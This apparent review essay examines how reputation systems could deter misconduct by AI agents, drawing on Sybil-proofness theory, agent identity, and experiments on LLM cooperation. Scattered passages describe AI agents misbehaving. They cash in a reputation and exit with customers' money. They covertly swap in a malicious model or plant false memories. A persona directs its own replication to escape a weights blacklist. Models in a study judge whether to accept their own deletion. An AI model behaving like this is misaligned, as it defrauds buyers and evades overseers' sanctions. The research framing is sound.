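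Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones makes the problem worse. If ten vouchers are enough, an attacker with ten accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes. If 1,000 honest participants test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can get 100 identities accepted by presenting a different one to each group of ten. Douceur concluded that participants would need nearly equal resources, would all have to test every identity at the same time, and would have to require more vouchers than there are bad participants.

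A registry might instead tolerate fake identities and look for a scoring formula that they can't distort. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a broad class of formulas will not work. They treat the ratings as a fixed network, where an arrow from one participant to another represents some amount of trust. A reputation function turns this network into scores. The function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, so that swapping two participants' names swaps their scores.

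Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, describes an attacker that can split itself into several identities and make them rate one another. It can divide the trust it receives from others among these identities, but it cannot increase the total. The theorem states that if a symmetric function ever ranks one participant above another, it cannot guarantee that no one will improve their rank by such an attack. Loiseau notes that this holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

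The proof is short when the number of identities is unlimited. Suppose the packaging company ranks below a rival. It creates a duplicate of the entire network, including itself and the rival, with the same ratings. The two halves of the network are now identical, so a symmetric function must give the rival and its duplicate the same score. The company controls the duplicate, so it now has an identity that ranks as high as the rival.

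PageRank, Google's original formula for ranking web pages, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable, as is a public registry that treats all raters alike. The theorem does not establish how much an attacker gains or that attacks succeed in every network. It also assumes that identities are free, so it does not apply to a registry that charges for them or checks who is behind them.

Some asymmetric schemes escape the theorem by measuring trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer checking a seller's score. Under the max-flow scheme, ratings are like pipes of different widths, and a seller's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the buyer. Trust can reach a seller's fake identities only through the seller's genuine ratings, so none of them can score higher than the seller did.

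A seller can still improve its rank under max-flow by lowering someone else's. Suppose a buyer gives one seller 2 units of trust and a rival seller 1, and the first seller passes its 2 units on to the rival. The rival scores 3 and the first seller 2. If the first seller stops passing trust, the rival drops to 1. PathRank prevents this by counting only the shortest chain of trust from the buyer, where a stronger rating makes a shorter link. A seller can then affect only participants who are further from the buyer than it is, and they already rank below it.

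These schemes discard useful information. Under PathRank, a hundred satisfied customers may count for no more than the one closest to the buyer. Under either scheme, a seller whom nobody in the buyer's network has rated gets no trust, so honest newcomers are again at a disadvantage. Protecting the score also may not be enough. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks in which participants work for one another.

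### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a defector gains the same amount however good its record is. But in most markets, a better record brings larger orders, which leave more to steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an AI agent that can cash in its reputation and start again. They have blockchain markets in mind, where registries such as ERC-8004 let anyone create a new agent identity cheaply.

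The agent's record has a level, F, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity, M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both lie between 0 and 1. Together they determine how much business customers give the agent. In the numerical examples this demand is v = √(F × M), so for an agent with excellent ratings (F = 0.9), demand is 0.3 if its record is thin (M = 0.1) and 0.9 if its record is mature (M = 0.9).

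In each round the agent either serves honestly or makes a one-time exit. If it serves honestly, it earns a fee of 0.06 for each unit of business and decides how much effort to make, which is costly but improves future ratings. If it exits, it takes 0.7 of each unit entrusted to it, pays a reset cost of 0.05 and starts again with F and M both at 0.01.

A simplified case, in which reputations hardly change from round to round, makes the choice easy to calculate. Let δ be 0.9. An honest agent collects its fees indefinitely, which is worth 0.06v/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6v. An agent that exits gets 0.7v at once, minus the reset cost, plus a small amount from honest work under its new name:

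0.7v − 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.006 ≈ 0.7v − 0.045

Exit is therefore more profitable when v is above about 0.45, because only an agent with a lot of business gains enough to outweigh the reset cost.

A deposit can change this. Suppose the agent must deposit 10 percent of the business it handles and loses it all if it exits, and that each unit of deposit costs the agent 0.03 a round because it could have used the money elsewhere. The table shows what each choice is worth.

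| Demand (v) | Honest, no deposit | Exit, no deposit | Honest, 10% deposit | Exit, 10% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.515 | 0.456 | 0.435 |

With the deposit, exit would benefit an agent only if v were above about 1.5, and v cannot exceed 1. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically with these values, letting ratings and maturity move a thousandth of the way towards their new values each round. Without a deposit, exit benefited agents with strong records but not those with weak ones. A large enough deposit removed the benefit for all agents, whatever their records.

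A larger reputation raises the value of both staying honest and exiting. Without a deposit, each additional unit of business adds 0.6 to the value of staying honest and 0.7 to the value of exiting, so a larger reputation makes exit more tempting. If δ were 0.95, future fees would be worth more and each unit would add 1.2 to the value of staying honest, which would reverse the effect. These comparisons become less reliable when records change quickly. In the numerical solutions with faster updating, a better record increased the temptation to exit in some situations and reduced it in others.

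An agent's punishment also depends on how much of its record survives if it keeps the same name. If one theft lowers its rating only from 0.9 to 0.81 and leaves its maturity intact, the agent may do better to keep that name than to start again. Gatta and colleagues found that misconduct was generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent was forced to restart. A registry that cautiously gives little weight to a single complaint could therefore make a large theft more attractive.

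Deposits can reduce the quality of honest work. An agent makes an effort now because better ratings will bring more business later. But more business also requires a larger deposit, so the agent keeps less of each additional fee. In the example above, the cost of a 10 percent deposit reduces the fee from 0.06 to 0.057. If the deposit were 30 percent and each unit deposited cost 0.075 a round, the agent would keep only 0.0375. Gatta and colleagues proved that, for an agent that always stays honest, a larger deposit never increases effort and may lower it. They recommend making the deposit no larger than needed to prevent exit.

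The model assumes that an agent always loses its deposit when it misbehaves. In practice, somebody has to decide whether the agent cheated or the boxes got damp in transit. Friedman and Resnick considered a forfeitable bond for each new name but noted that, unlike an entry fee, a bond requires a central authority to judge conduct.

In blockchain networks where the same deposit backs several services, an attacker may split its deposit among several identities. It may then keep some of them out of an attack, or attack with several at once. Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025) proved in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* that no single rule for forfeiting deposits prevents both.

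### Building a record on small jobs

The most direct way to exploit a reputation system is to complete many small jobs honestly and then cheat on a large one. In the earlier example, with b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, an established agent offered a job ten times the usual size saves 10 by taking the benefit and not doing its part. If newcomers pay dues for one round, it loses only 1.6 by renaming. Even if it could never trade again, it would lose only 4, the present value of all its future business at the usual size.

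Longer dues deter larger thefts, but they also reduce what honest newcomers can earn. If newcomers had to help for three rounds without receiving anything, a defector would lose about 3.9 by renaming. An honest newcomer could then expect to earn only 0.12 in total, and with a fourth round of dues it would do better to stay away. In this example, no level of dues that honest newcomers would accept makes the large job safe.

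Weighting ratings by the value of each job can help show how little a record of small jobs is worth, but it may do so too late to protect the buyer. Suppose a selling agent fills 50 orders of $20 each and then disappears with the payment for a $5,000 order. Its record was 100 percent positive before the theft under either method. Afterward, it is 98 percent positive if every rating counts equally and 17 percent positive if ratings count in proportion to value, but the agent has already abandoned the name. The buyer would have needed to see that the earlier orders totaled only $1,000 and to limit its first order accordingly.

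The seller could inflate that total by trading with its own fake identities. If the marketplace charges 2 percent on each sale, recording $5,000 of fake sales costs $100. To make a $5,000 theft unprofitable, buyers would have to require $250,000 of recorded sales, which few honest small businesses would have.

A registry can require a record to build up over time, so that an agent cannot earn a good reputation in an afternoon. Maturity in Gatta and colleagues' model works this way, because each round can close at most a fixed share of the gap between the current value and 1. If that share is 1 percent, even an agent with maximum activity needs about 68 rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.5. The delay is a weaker obstacle for an operator that can build up a hundred identities at the same time, and it also makes honest newcomers wait.

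A registry can also give old evidence less weight, as Cairn does. An agent then can't rely on good work it did long ago. But a recent burst of small jobs still counts almost fully, and evidence of past cheating fades too. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) combines this decay with giving less weight to trust that comes through long chains or from poorly connected parts of the network. This limits what an attacker can gain from fake identities but does not eliminate it.

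## What an AI agent's reputation is a record of

A seller can also make its record misleading without changing its name. Suppose the packaging company's selling agent has filled 100 orders, 98 of them well. The company then replaces the model behind the agent with a cheaper one that gets three orders in ten wrong. After ten more orders, seven of them filled well, the registry shows 105 good orders out of 110, or 95 percent, but the next order has only a 70 percent chance of going well.

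Partly because of swaps like this, Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents.

### The argument that agents cannot have reputations

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a feedback loop. People observe what someone does, judge it and keep a record. The record affects how much work that person gets, and that work gives people more conduct to observe. They draw on biology, game theory and economics to list eight conditions that the loop needs, and they argue that four features of language-model agents break them.

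| Condition | What it requires | What breaks it, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Whoever earned the rating still carries it | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Iteration | The same parties meet repeatedly | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Memory | Both the offender and the community remember | Detachable memory, free copying |
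| Observability | Others see the conduct or get reliable reports | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Social learning | Others see what happens to offenders and adjust | Detachable memory, free copying |

An operator can change each part of an agent's configuration separately, and a single name may even refer to a team of agents running on different models.

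A model's persona, the character it presents, also changes easily. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In other work, models drifted from their trained character about seven times faster in therapy-style and philosophical conversations.

An agent's memory is detachable because it is stored outside the fixed weights, where the operator can wipe it and outsiders can tamper with it. One attack planted false memories with 98.2 percent success using only ordinary queries. An operator can also delete a punished agent and start an identical copy within seconds, and a rival can imitate a trusted agent closely enough to benefit from its credibility.

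Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and cannot be easily duplicated. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. The score belongs to a name, but a different personality may be acting from one meeting to the next. Courts have struggled with cases involving the disorder for over a century. Hu and colleagues expect AI agents to be even harder to deal with because the agents lack even a shared body.

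They conclude that governance should constrain agents beforehand instead of rating them afterwards. They would tie an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the rating. Software would continuously compare the agent's actions with its declared specification and restrict or shut down the agent if it deviated. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change must be to count, and that developers of monitoring tools would face an arms race.

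RepuNet, one of their own examples, suggests that the conclusion is too strong. This reputation system for simulated language-model agents sustained cooperation. Hu and colleagues explain that its designers kept identities and configurations stable and left out adversaries. If so, language models can support a reputation system under the right conditions, and the practical problem is how far anyone can maintain those conditions in an open market.

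### The name and the configuration

Hu and colleagues' most useful distinction is between the name that people rate, which they call the container, and the configuration that determines how the agent acts. Existing schemes identify a web address, a digital wallet or a registered name. ERC-8004, for instance, attaches a reputation to a wallet, and the operator can replace everything about the agent while keeping the wallet. The comparison with an aircraft's tail number fails because modifying an aircraft requires a new certificate and leaves physical traces, while an operator can change an agent silently.

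*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers a valid identity, builds a high reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. The paper proposes binding the name to the model, its measured behaviour and a responsible human. But many swaps are innocent. Cloud providers routinely update the models they supply, sometimes without telling the businesses that use them, and the new version may be better.

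The more often such changes happen, the less informative the record is. Let s be the chance each week that something important changes behind the name without buyers finding out. A rating that is n weeks old still describes the present configuration with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is 2 percent, or about one change a year, a ten-week-old rating has an 82 percent chance of still being relevant. If s is 10 percent, that chance falls to 35 percent.

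A longer record does not solve this. If the seller gets one rating a week, the expected number of ratings that describe its present configuration cannot exceed 1/s, which is 50 in the first case and 10 in the second. But a seller with 1,000 orders a day could build an informative record within hours of an update. A record therefore predicts better when evidence arrives quickly relative to how often the configuration changes, as it will for some agents.

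### Who has to bear the loss

A bad rating deters misconduct only if it hurts someone who could have prevented the misconduct. In the weekly box purchase, a seller that expects a long relationship earns nearly twice as much from honesty as from cheating. If the packaging company receives those payoffs, it has a reason to choose a model that ships good boxes, even if the model has no concept of reputation. Switching to a cheaper model, like switching to thinner cardboard, would then save the company money now but lose it customers later.

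A change of configuration can therefore make a record less informative without making it useless as a deterrent, but it deters only if customers notice the change. If the registry still shows 95 percent after the swap, few of them will leave, and the company may keep the cheap model.

The company may also leave the choice to the agent. An agent that tries to maximise its profit on each order separately behaves as though δ were 0, and will cheat even though this loses its operator future business. If the operator tells it to value future orders and explains that buyers check the registry, honesty becomes the better choice by the same calculation. The agent does not have to remember an earlier punishment, because it receives these instructions every Monday.

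Hu and colleagues claim that punishing an agent can serve none of the four usual purposes of punishment. They imagine telling an agent that it has been in jail. It may express regret and promise to reform, but it loses the lesson when its context resets. This is a good argument that punishment can't rehabilitate an agent, because rehabilitation requires a lasting change in the offender. But deterrence requires only that the agent expects a loss when it makes its choice. A fine, for example, can deter people who have never had to pay one.

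Hu and colleagues also maintain that an offender must experience a damaged reputation as harmful, and they cite brain-imaging research in which social exclusion activated a region associated with physical pain. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *How to Count AIs*. They argue that a sanction can influence any competent goal-directed system, even one without consciousness or fear, if it makes the system's goals harder to reach and the system learns about it in time. They note that even bacteria change course in response to nutrients and toxins.

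Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, offer a precedent from maritime law. When a ship's owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. The threat of arrest deters the owner, who would lose a valuable asset, but it has no effect on the ship. Leibo and colleagues also imagine an AI system that pays its own server costs and outlives its owner. Seizing its funds could compensate victims and stop the system, but the threat of seizure would deter it only if it plans ahead and its plans depend on keeping the money.

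Suffering matters more for retribution, another of the four purposes. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 3,559 people who wanted to punish AI systems while recognising that this would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution. A buyer of boxes doesn't need retribution if the threat of lost business leads to better boxes.

### Companies, operators and agents that learn

Hu and colleagues anticipate the objection that companies have no bodies but still have reputations. They reply that there are people behind a company: shareholders lose wealth, executives may face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This is right, but it also means that a name without a body can have an effective reputation as long as people behind it bear the loss. The reply therefore counts only against agents that have nobody behind them, unlike the packaging company's agent.

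They answer the suggestion to hold operators accountable by describing three stages:

- Today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences, and here Hu and colleagues accept the suggestion.
- As agents delegate to other agents, a human may take the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. A bad reputation can still push the company at the top of the chain to choose its subcontractors carefully, but the pressure weakens with every link it cannot observe.
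- Some agents may have no responsible human at all, for example because their owners abandoned them or because they earn enough to run themselves. Hu and colleagues' reply is strongest here.

They believe that agents are moving towards the last two stages. Even at those stages, reputation might deter an agent that values future income, because the choice between honest work and a one-time exit, which Gatta and colleagues model, is the same whether the agent or someone controlling it decides.

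Another objection is that future agents may keep learning while in use, so that sanctions have a lasting effect on them. Hu and colleagues reply that continual learning would also make an agent's behaviour change constantly. This would make prediction harder, because older ratings become less relevant as the agent learns. Learning could help deterrence, because an agent that loses customers after shipping thin boxes might stop shipping them. But it might equally learn to ship them only to customers who never measure the cardboard.

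### Where to attach a bad mark

When thin boxes arrive, the registry has to decide which entity to record the complaint against. Arbel and colleagues show the danger of choosing wrongly with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them prospers, Anna will happily confess to Betty's offences, and only punishing both will work. To deter an agent directly, a sanction has to fall on everyone who shares its goals, which means Betty alone in the first case and both twins in the second.

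An AI agent offers at least five places to attach a mark.

| Bearer of the record | What a bad mark predicts | Whom it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| One running instance | The rest of that instance's work | Possibly nobody, if it has already ended |
| Model weights | Faults that come from training | The developer and everyone who uses the model |
| Persona | Conduct while the persona stays in place | Everyone who uses that persona |
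| Whole system | Conduct until someone changes a part | The operator and anyone running a copy |
| Operator | How well it chooses and supervises agents | The operator, through all its agents |

An instance is usually too short-lived for a reputation to be useful. Arbel and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI agents improve someone's home internet connection by using a defence contractor's network. When investigators arrive three months later, several of the agents no longer exist. A mark against one of those instances couldn't be used to predict its behaviour or punish it, and a new instance with the same instructions could do the same thing again with a clean record.

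A mark against the weights, by contrast, could fall on thousands of businesses whose agents had done nothing wrong. According to Hu and colleagues, most of the agents listed in the 2025 AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Before adding the mark, the registry could check whether the weights caused the problem. Suppose one company's agent sends thin boxes in 20 percent of its orders. If the model were the cause, 200 orders from other companies using it for similar work should include about 40 thin ones. If they include only two, the cause is more likely to be the company's own instructions or stock. If there are about 40, a mark against the model warns buyers correctly and gives the developer a reason to fix it.

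An agent can drop its persona while the persona's name stays on the screen. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that agents went back to introducing themselves as Claude, the underlying model's default identity, after the system prompt stopped asserting their persona, even when they had already spent fifteen turns of conversation in it. The researchers tested only self-description, by asking the agents who was speaking, and an agent might change its name without changing how it negotiates. Still, a buyer learns little from a persona's rating if the persona can lapse without any visible sign.

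A reputation meant to predict behaviour is best attached to the whole system, because all its parts together produce the behaviour. An identical copy that has never sold a box is innocent of the earlier offence, but it will probably behave the same way in the same circumstances, so buyers are right to be wary of it. Punishing its operator is harder to justify, especially if that operator installed the copy in good faith.

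It is also difficult to say when a system has become a different one. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* separates authorised continuity, which depends on whether the right people approved each change and preserved the agent's state, from whether the agent still behaves as before. An operator could follow every continuity rule and still end up with a worse seller. But if the registry resets the record after every small change to the prompt, an agent whose prompt changes weekly and who makes one sale a week will never have more than one rating.

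The operator is usually the best target for deterrence, since it chooses the configuration and loses business when its reputation suffers. If it runs 50 agents and one of them cheats, a mark against the operator also harms the other 49, but it gives the operator a reason to check them all. The mark is less fair when the operator had little control, such as when an outsider hijacked the agent by hiding instructions in a document it had to read. The operator's reputation is also only a rough guide to any one agent, because a careful operator can have one bad configuration.

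Flanagan observes that different reasons for identifying an agent require different information about it. Similarly, where a registry should record a complaint depends on how the complaint will be used. It could record the complaint under the agent's configuration, to help buyers judge what to expect from the next order, and also under the operator, so that the operator can lose business because of it.

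### What an agent takes itself to be

If an agent makes its own long-term plans, its view of what it is may affect which threats influence it. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues studied this in *The Artificial Self* (2026). According to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, they used system prompts to give models different boundaries for the self, such as the instance, the weights or the persona. They measured the models' conduct on a misalignment task and asked which identities the models preferred. They argue that changing the boundary can change behaviour as much as changing the model's goals can. They also showed that a trained persona could direct its own replication into fresh weights, which a blacklist of the old weights would not cover.

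*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* describes models trained to identify with different things, such as their weights or their running instance. One scenario asked each model to approve a plan to shut down its current deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to another system. Models trained to identify with their weights approved in 74 percent of cases if the replacement was identical and in 18 percent if it was unrelated. Models trained to identify with their running instance approved in 11 and 5 percent, respectively. Closing one seller's account might therefore matter little to an agent that identifies with its weights, if identical copies kept trading, but a great deal to one that identifies with its running instance. However, the models were answering hypothetical questions and had nothing to lose.

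Hu and colleagues also cite Douglas and colleagues' finding that an interviewer's expectations affect how models describe themselves. Douglas and colleagues take such results as a reason to help AI systems develop coherent and cooperative ideas of themselves, while Hu and colleagues object that a coherent persona is still only a persona. A coherent idea of itself could be enough for sanctions to deter a system, if that idea matches what the sanctions affect. But an operator who can use a prompt to set what the system counts as itself can also change it to exclude whatever the sanctions affect.

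### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose using the law to create a suitable bearer of reputation. They distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI system's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which identifies a lasting agent with coherent goals of its own. They want both because humans cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They point out that if a shop employee commits a murder, the law does not punish only the shop.

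Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. It can hold property, make contracts and appear in court. A public registry lists its owners and its cryptographic keys. The AI manager that holds the main key can give other agents limited permissions, such as inspecting an account without changing it or spending up to $100. Every action taken with a valid key legally belongs to the A-corp, whichever model or instance performed it, so a court does not have to decide how many agents were involved.

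The owners would make thin identity possible. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from competition for resources. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and would hold both through the A-corp. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would have a reason to choose and monitor its subordinates carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Those that survived would act more or less as single agents, with a shared reputation and assets at stake.

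Such an entity would help more with deterrence than with prediction. A valid key proves that an agent may sign for the A-corp, but the A-corp could have replaced every model since its last good delivery. Its managers and owners would still have something to lose from a bad replacement, though the deterrent is weak if they have invested little in the A-corp. An A-corp with $5,000 in assets may risk them for a $50,000 fraud if it can move the proceeds out of reach. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, but would let courts hold them personally liable when an A-corp has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud.

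The prediction that A-corps will organise themselves is untested, and it assumes that their managers have goals that extend well beyond a single task. Competition might also take a long time to remove a badly run A-corp, and it could do a lot of harm in the meantime.

Hu and colleagues object that A-corps would rearrange liability without making the agent itself answerable to its reputation. A buyer may not mind, as long as someone who can improve the boxes would lose money by shipping thin ones. But reputation works only on those who depend on other people's willingness to deal with them, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to check its rating. Partly for this reason, Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to operate through a registered A-corp.

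## Whether language-model agents respond to reputation

Reputation can deter misconduct only if an agent, or whoever instructs it, will give up a gain now to be trusted later. Researchers have tested whether language models do this in simple games, with very different results. When models could look up the past conduct of strangers they met, they mostly defected in one large study and mostly cooperated in another.

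### Strangers with records

In CoopEval, the study with the weaker results, Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of sustaining cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs are those of the box purchase.
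- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, until both charge 2.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more in the other's business, and the other decides whether to share the returns.
- **Public goods game:** three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before they split it equally.

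In the baseline, the models played a single round. In the repeated condition, they played the same partners again with a continuation probability of 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. In the two reputation conditions, they met new partners each round. In one, they saw the partner's last three rounds, and in the other they also saw the records of the players that partner had faced, and of those players' partners.

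The remaining two arrangements, mediators and contracts, don't rely on memory. A mediator is a published rule that chooses actions for any player who delegates to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A contract attaches payments to actions, such as requiring a defector to pay the other player 2 points. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

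The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates fully.

| Game | Single round | Repetition | Partner's own record | Higher-order records | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
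| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| All four | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these numbers are also the share of cooperative moves. But in the trust game, the two players earn 20 points between them whenever the first one invests, even if the second keeps everything. The score of 0.67 therefore shows that first players usually invested, but not how often second players shared.

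In theory, either repetition or reputation can sustain full cooperation at these settings, so the gap between their effects is striking. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator gains 1 point and stays on the record for three rounds. If partners respond by defecting, the original defector loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 ≈ 1.95 points. The strategies that sustain full cooperation are simple, and the models had the same goal in every condition.

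Mutual defection is also an equilibrium under every arrangement, so the theory doesn't guarantee cooperation. A contract makes mutual cooperation easier to reach. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. A model that signs such a contract doesn't need to predict anyone's behaviour, whereas a model that cooperates to build a good record has to guess how strangers will interpret it. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58 percent of the models' explanations in the reputation conditions, more than under any other arrangement.

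### What a good record earned

In the reputation conditions, the models punished partners that had defected in the previous round by defecting against them 80 to 100 percent of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. This reverses the "paying your dues" equilibrium, in which newcomers get worse terms than established players. An agent that could rename itself freely in such a market might do so even after behaving well.

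A milder possible explanation is that the models simply became more cautious as the game went on. Every player in CoopEval is new in the first round and nobody joins later, so the models never had to choose between a proven cooperator and a newcomer. Some records were also bad from the start. All models except the two Gemini versions defected 50 to 100 percent of the time in the first round of the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game when they knew that their partners would change.

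To make cooperation worthwhile, partners must reward cooperators as well as punish defectors. If partners in the prisoner's dilemma look only at an agent's last move, the next partner must be at least 62.5 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. This is the same threshold as in the earlier example with changing partners. For example, if partners cooperate with a defector 20 percent of the time, they must cooperate with a cooperator at least 82.5 percent of the time.

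The average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23 with higher-order records, even though these should help a model distinguish a justified punishment from a defection. Tewolde and colleagues presented the records as nested lists of who had played whom, and suspect that models handle long histories badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the visible history from three rounds to two raised cooperation from 36 to 54 percent with higher-order records, and from 41 to 49 percent with partners' own records. A registry that gives a buyer every relevant fact may therefore work less well than one that gives a short verdict.

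Another result seems to contradict the theory. Cooperation should rise with δ, because a longer future makes a good record more valuable. But with partners' own records, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 54 percent at δ = 0.7 to 41 percent at 0.8 and 32 percent at 0.9. Part of this drop may come from the scoring. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted later ones less, according to δ. The first round counts for about 30 percent of the score at δ = 0.7 but only about 10 percent at 0.9. If cooperation declines as bad records accumulate, the score would fall as δ rises even if the models behaved identically at every δ.

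The models could use records when they had less reason to cheat. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. Average payoffs rose from 3.67 out of 5 in a single round to 4.96 with partners' own records, the highest of any arrangement. In this game, a player only needs the record to tell whether its partner will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure its partner will cooperate still gains by defecting, unless it expects later partners to respond to the defection.

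Models seem to handle fixed partners more easily. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as, or better than, the best of these strategies, including tit-for-tat. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate against defection and sometimes forgive it.

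CoopEval also simulated what happens if users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. Scores under repetition, mediation and contracts rose to at least 0.99, while the single-round score fell to 0.02. CoopEval could not run this simulation for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on the whole population's history rather than on a single match-up. It is therefore unknown whether competition between models would also raise scores under reputation.

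### When agents can gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that agents cooperated much more when they could talk about one another. Nine agents running on the same model take turns as donor and recipient. A donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. No pair meets twice, so a donor can benefit from giving only if other agents hear about it.

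The researchers told each agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They tested eight models under varying conditions. The table shows the percentage of the time that donors cooperated. Unless a column is labelled otherwise, the agents were told that the game would continue indefinitely, with δ = 0.99.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, donors also report |
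|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 94 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 65 | 52 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 0 | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 1 | 24 | 54 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 0 | 71 |

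Averaged over the eight models, gossip raised cooperation from about 6 to 86 percent. Two of the models, o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek, responded to how much a reputation was worth. With these payoffs, maintaining a good reputation benefits a player overall only if δ is at least 1/5. Both models cooperated in at least 80 percent of cases above that threshold and almost never below it. They also stopped cooperating when they knew which round would be the last, as standard theory predicts for self-interested players.

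GPT-4o mini cooperated almost regardless of the incentives once gossip was available. This would benefit its partners, but deterrence does not explain its behaviour, and a defector could exploit it. A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a reputation system works. A better test is whether cooperation falls when a good reputation no longer brings a benefit.

Different stakes probably explain part of the contrast with CoopEval. By the formula q ≥ c/(δb), honesty gives the higher payoff in the gossip game if at least about 20 percent of future partners hear of a defection, compared with 62.5 percent in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. Agents in the gossip game also met only copies of the same model, while CoopEval mixed strong models with weak ones. The gossip prompts included a short guide to finding an equilibrium, although o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek cooperated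 fully without it.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a version in which both players in each meeting choose at once, as in CoopEval. With gossip, cooperation averaged about 65 percent across the eight models, ranging from 17 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 100 percent for the reasoning version of DeepSeek. Much of the variation therefore comes from the choice of game and model.

Language seems to help too. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 without explaining which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after they explained the code, several models still did worse than with full messages. A recipient who writes that a donor's repeated defections harm everyone reports an action and tells the community how to judge it. In CoopEval, each model had to work out that judgement alone from raw logs.

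### Liars, sellers and altruists

Some of the gossip was false. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected. Zhu and colleagues also added an adversary that always defected and never posted, and the other agents cooperated with it less and less as reports accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars, partly because they could compare the public messages with their own experience.

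These adversaries had to keep their names, so the experiments test resistance to lying and free-riding but not to whitewashing.

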